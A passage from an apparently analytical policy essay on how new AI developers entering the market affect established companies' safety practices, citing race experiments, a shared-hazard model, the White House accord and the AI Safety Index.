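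### How an entrant can change the companies already there

The decomposition records where a change took place, but not what caused it. Suppose two developers each score 10 for their practice and a third enters at 4. The older companies then cut their own practice to 9 to keep up:

change inside continuing companies: 9 − 10 = −1

effect of entry: (9 + 9 + 4) ÷ 3 − 9 ≈ −1.67.

The formula attributes one point of the decline to the older companies, though they would not have changed without the newcomer. A competitor clause authorizes a company in advance to respond to a competitor in this way.

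*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this mechanism. Participants raced an opponent and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave similarly, a newcomer that starts behind would choose unsafe development first, and the leaders would then follow. But participants in an idealised game don't answer to regulators or have a reputation to lose, so the experiment is better evidence that people have this tendency than that AI companies act on it.

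In theory, the entry of new companies can raise the total risk even if the older ones don't become less careful. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), labs compete for a commercial prize that depends on when they reach advanced AI, and a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out what all of them stood to gain. Adding labs can lead each one to devote a smaller share of its computing power to research, but the total risk still rises in the paper's calibrated cases because a catastrophe could start in more places. The model leaves out revenue from ordinary customers, which is much of what real developers compete for.

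There is little direct evidence that the less cautious companies have changed the leaders' practice. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its pause commitment, but its closest competitors are OpenAI and Google, which have the next-best safety scores. None of the leaders' published revisions followed a particular release by xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral. The best example of older companies adopting newer ones' practice is military work. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually abandoned their bans on it between 2024 and 2026, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence contracts. But the contracts are valuable enough to explain the change without any influence from the newer companies.

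Leading companies can also influence newer entrants. xAI published a framework after the leaders had made doing so normal, and in September 2026 it signed the White House accord alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### Why drift and entry need different remedies

Comparing current practice with the original version can help a company that has drifted, but it would do little about one that was never careful. That kind of company needs an enforceable minimum standard that applies whether or not it has promised anything.

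*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* supports common rules for a related reason. In its model, restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. The institute's reviewers, however, thought companies should honour pause commitments whatever their competitors do. The two positions can be reconciled, because a company that stops at a dangerous threshold protects people from its own model, which is worthwhile even if it barely slows the industry.

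*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that labs cooperate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. This could make good safeguards cheaper, which would help with newcomers that lack the means to build their own, but less with those that don't want safeguards.

The White House accord is a partial step toward a common standard, since it includes Meta and xAI as well as the leading companies. President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But all six signatories are American, so the accord doesn't cover Mistral or the Chinese developers, and new companies can decline to sign.

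Laws can also miss newcomers. New York's $500 million revenue threshold spares small companies much paperwork, but a well-funded entrant could train a dangerous model while its revenue was still far below that.

A company's exit could also mislead lawmakers who judge a rule by the industry's average score. If a strict law drove Mistral out of the market, the average in the AI Safety Index would rise from 1.27 to 1.39 even though no company had become more careful. People who had already downloaded Mistral's models could keep using them.
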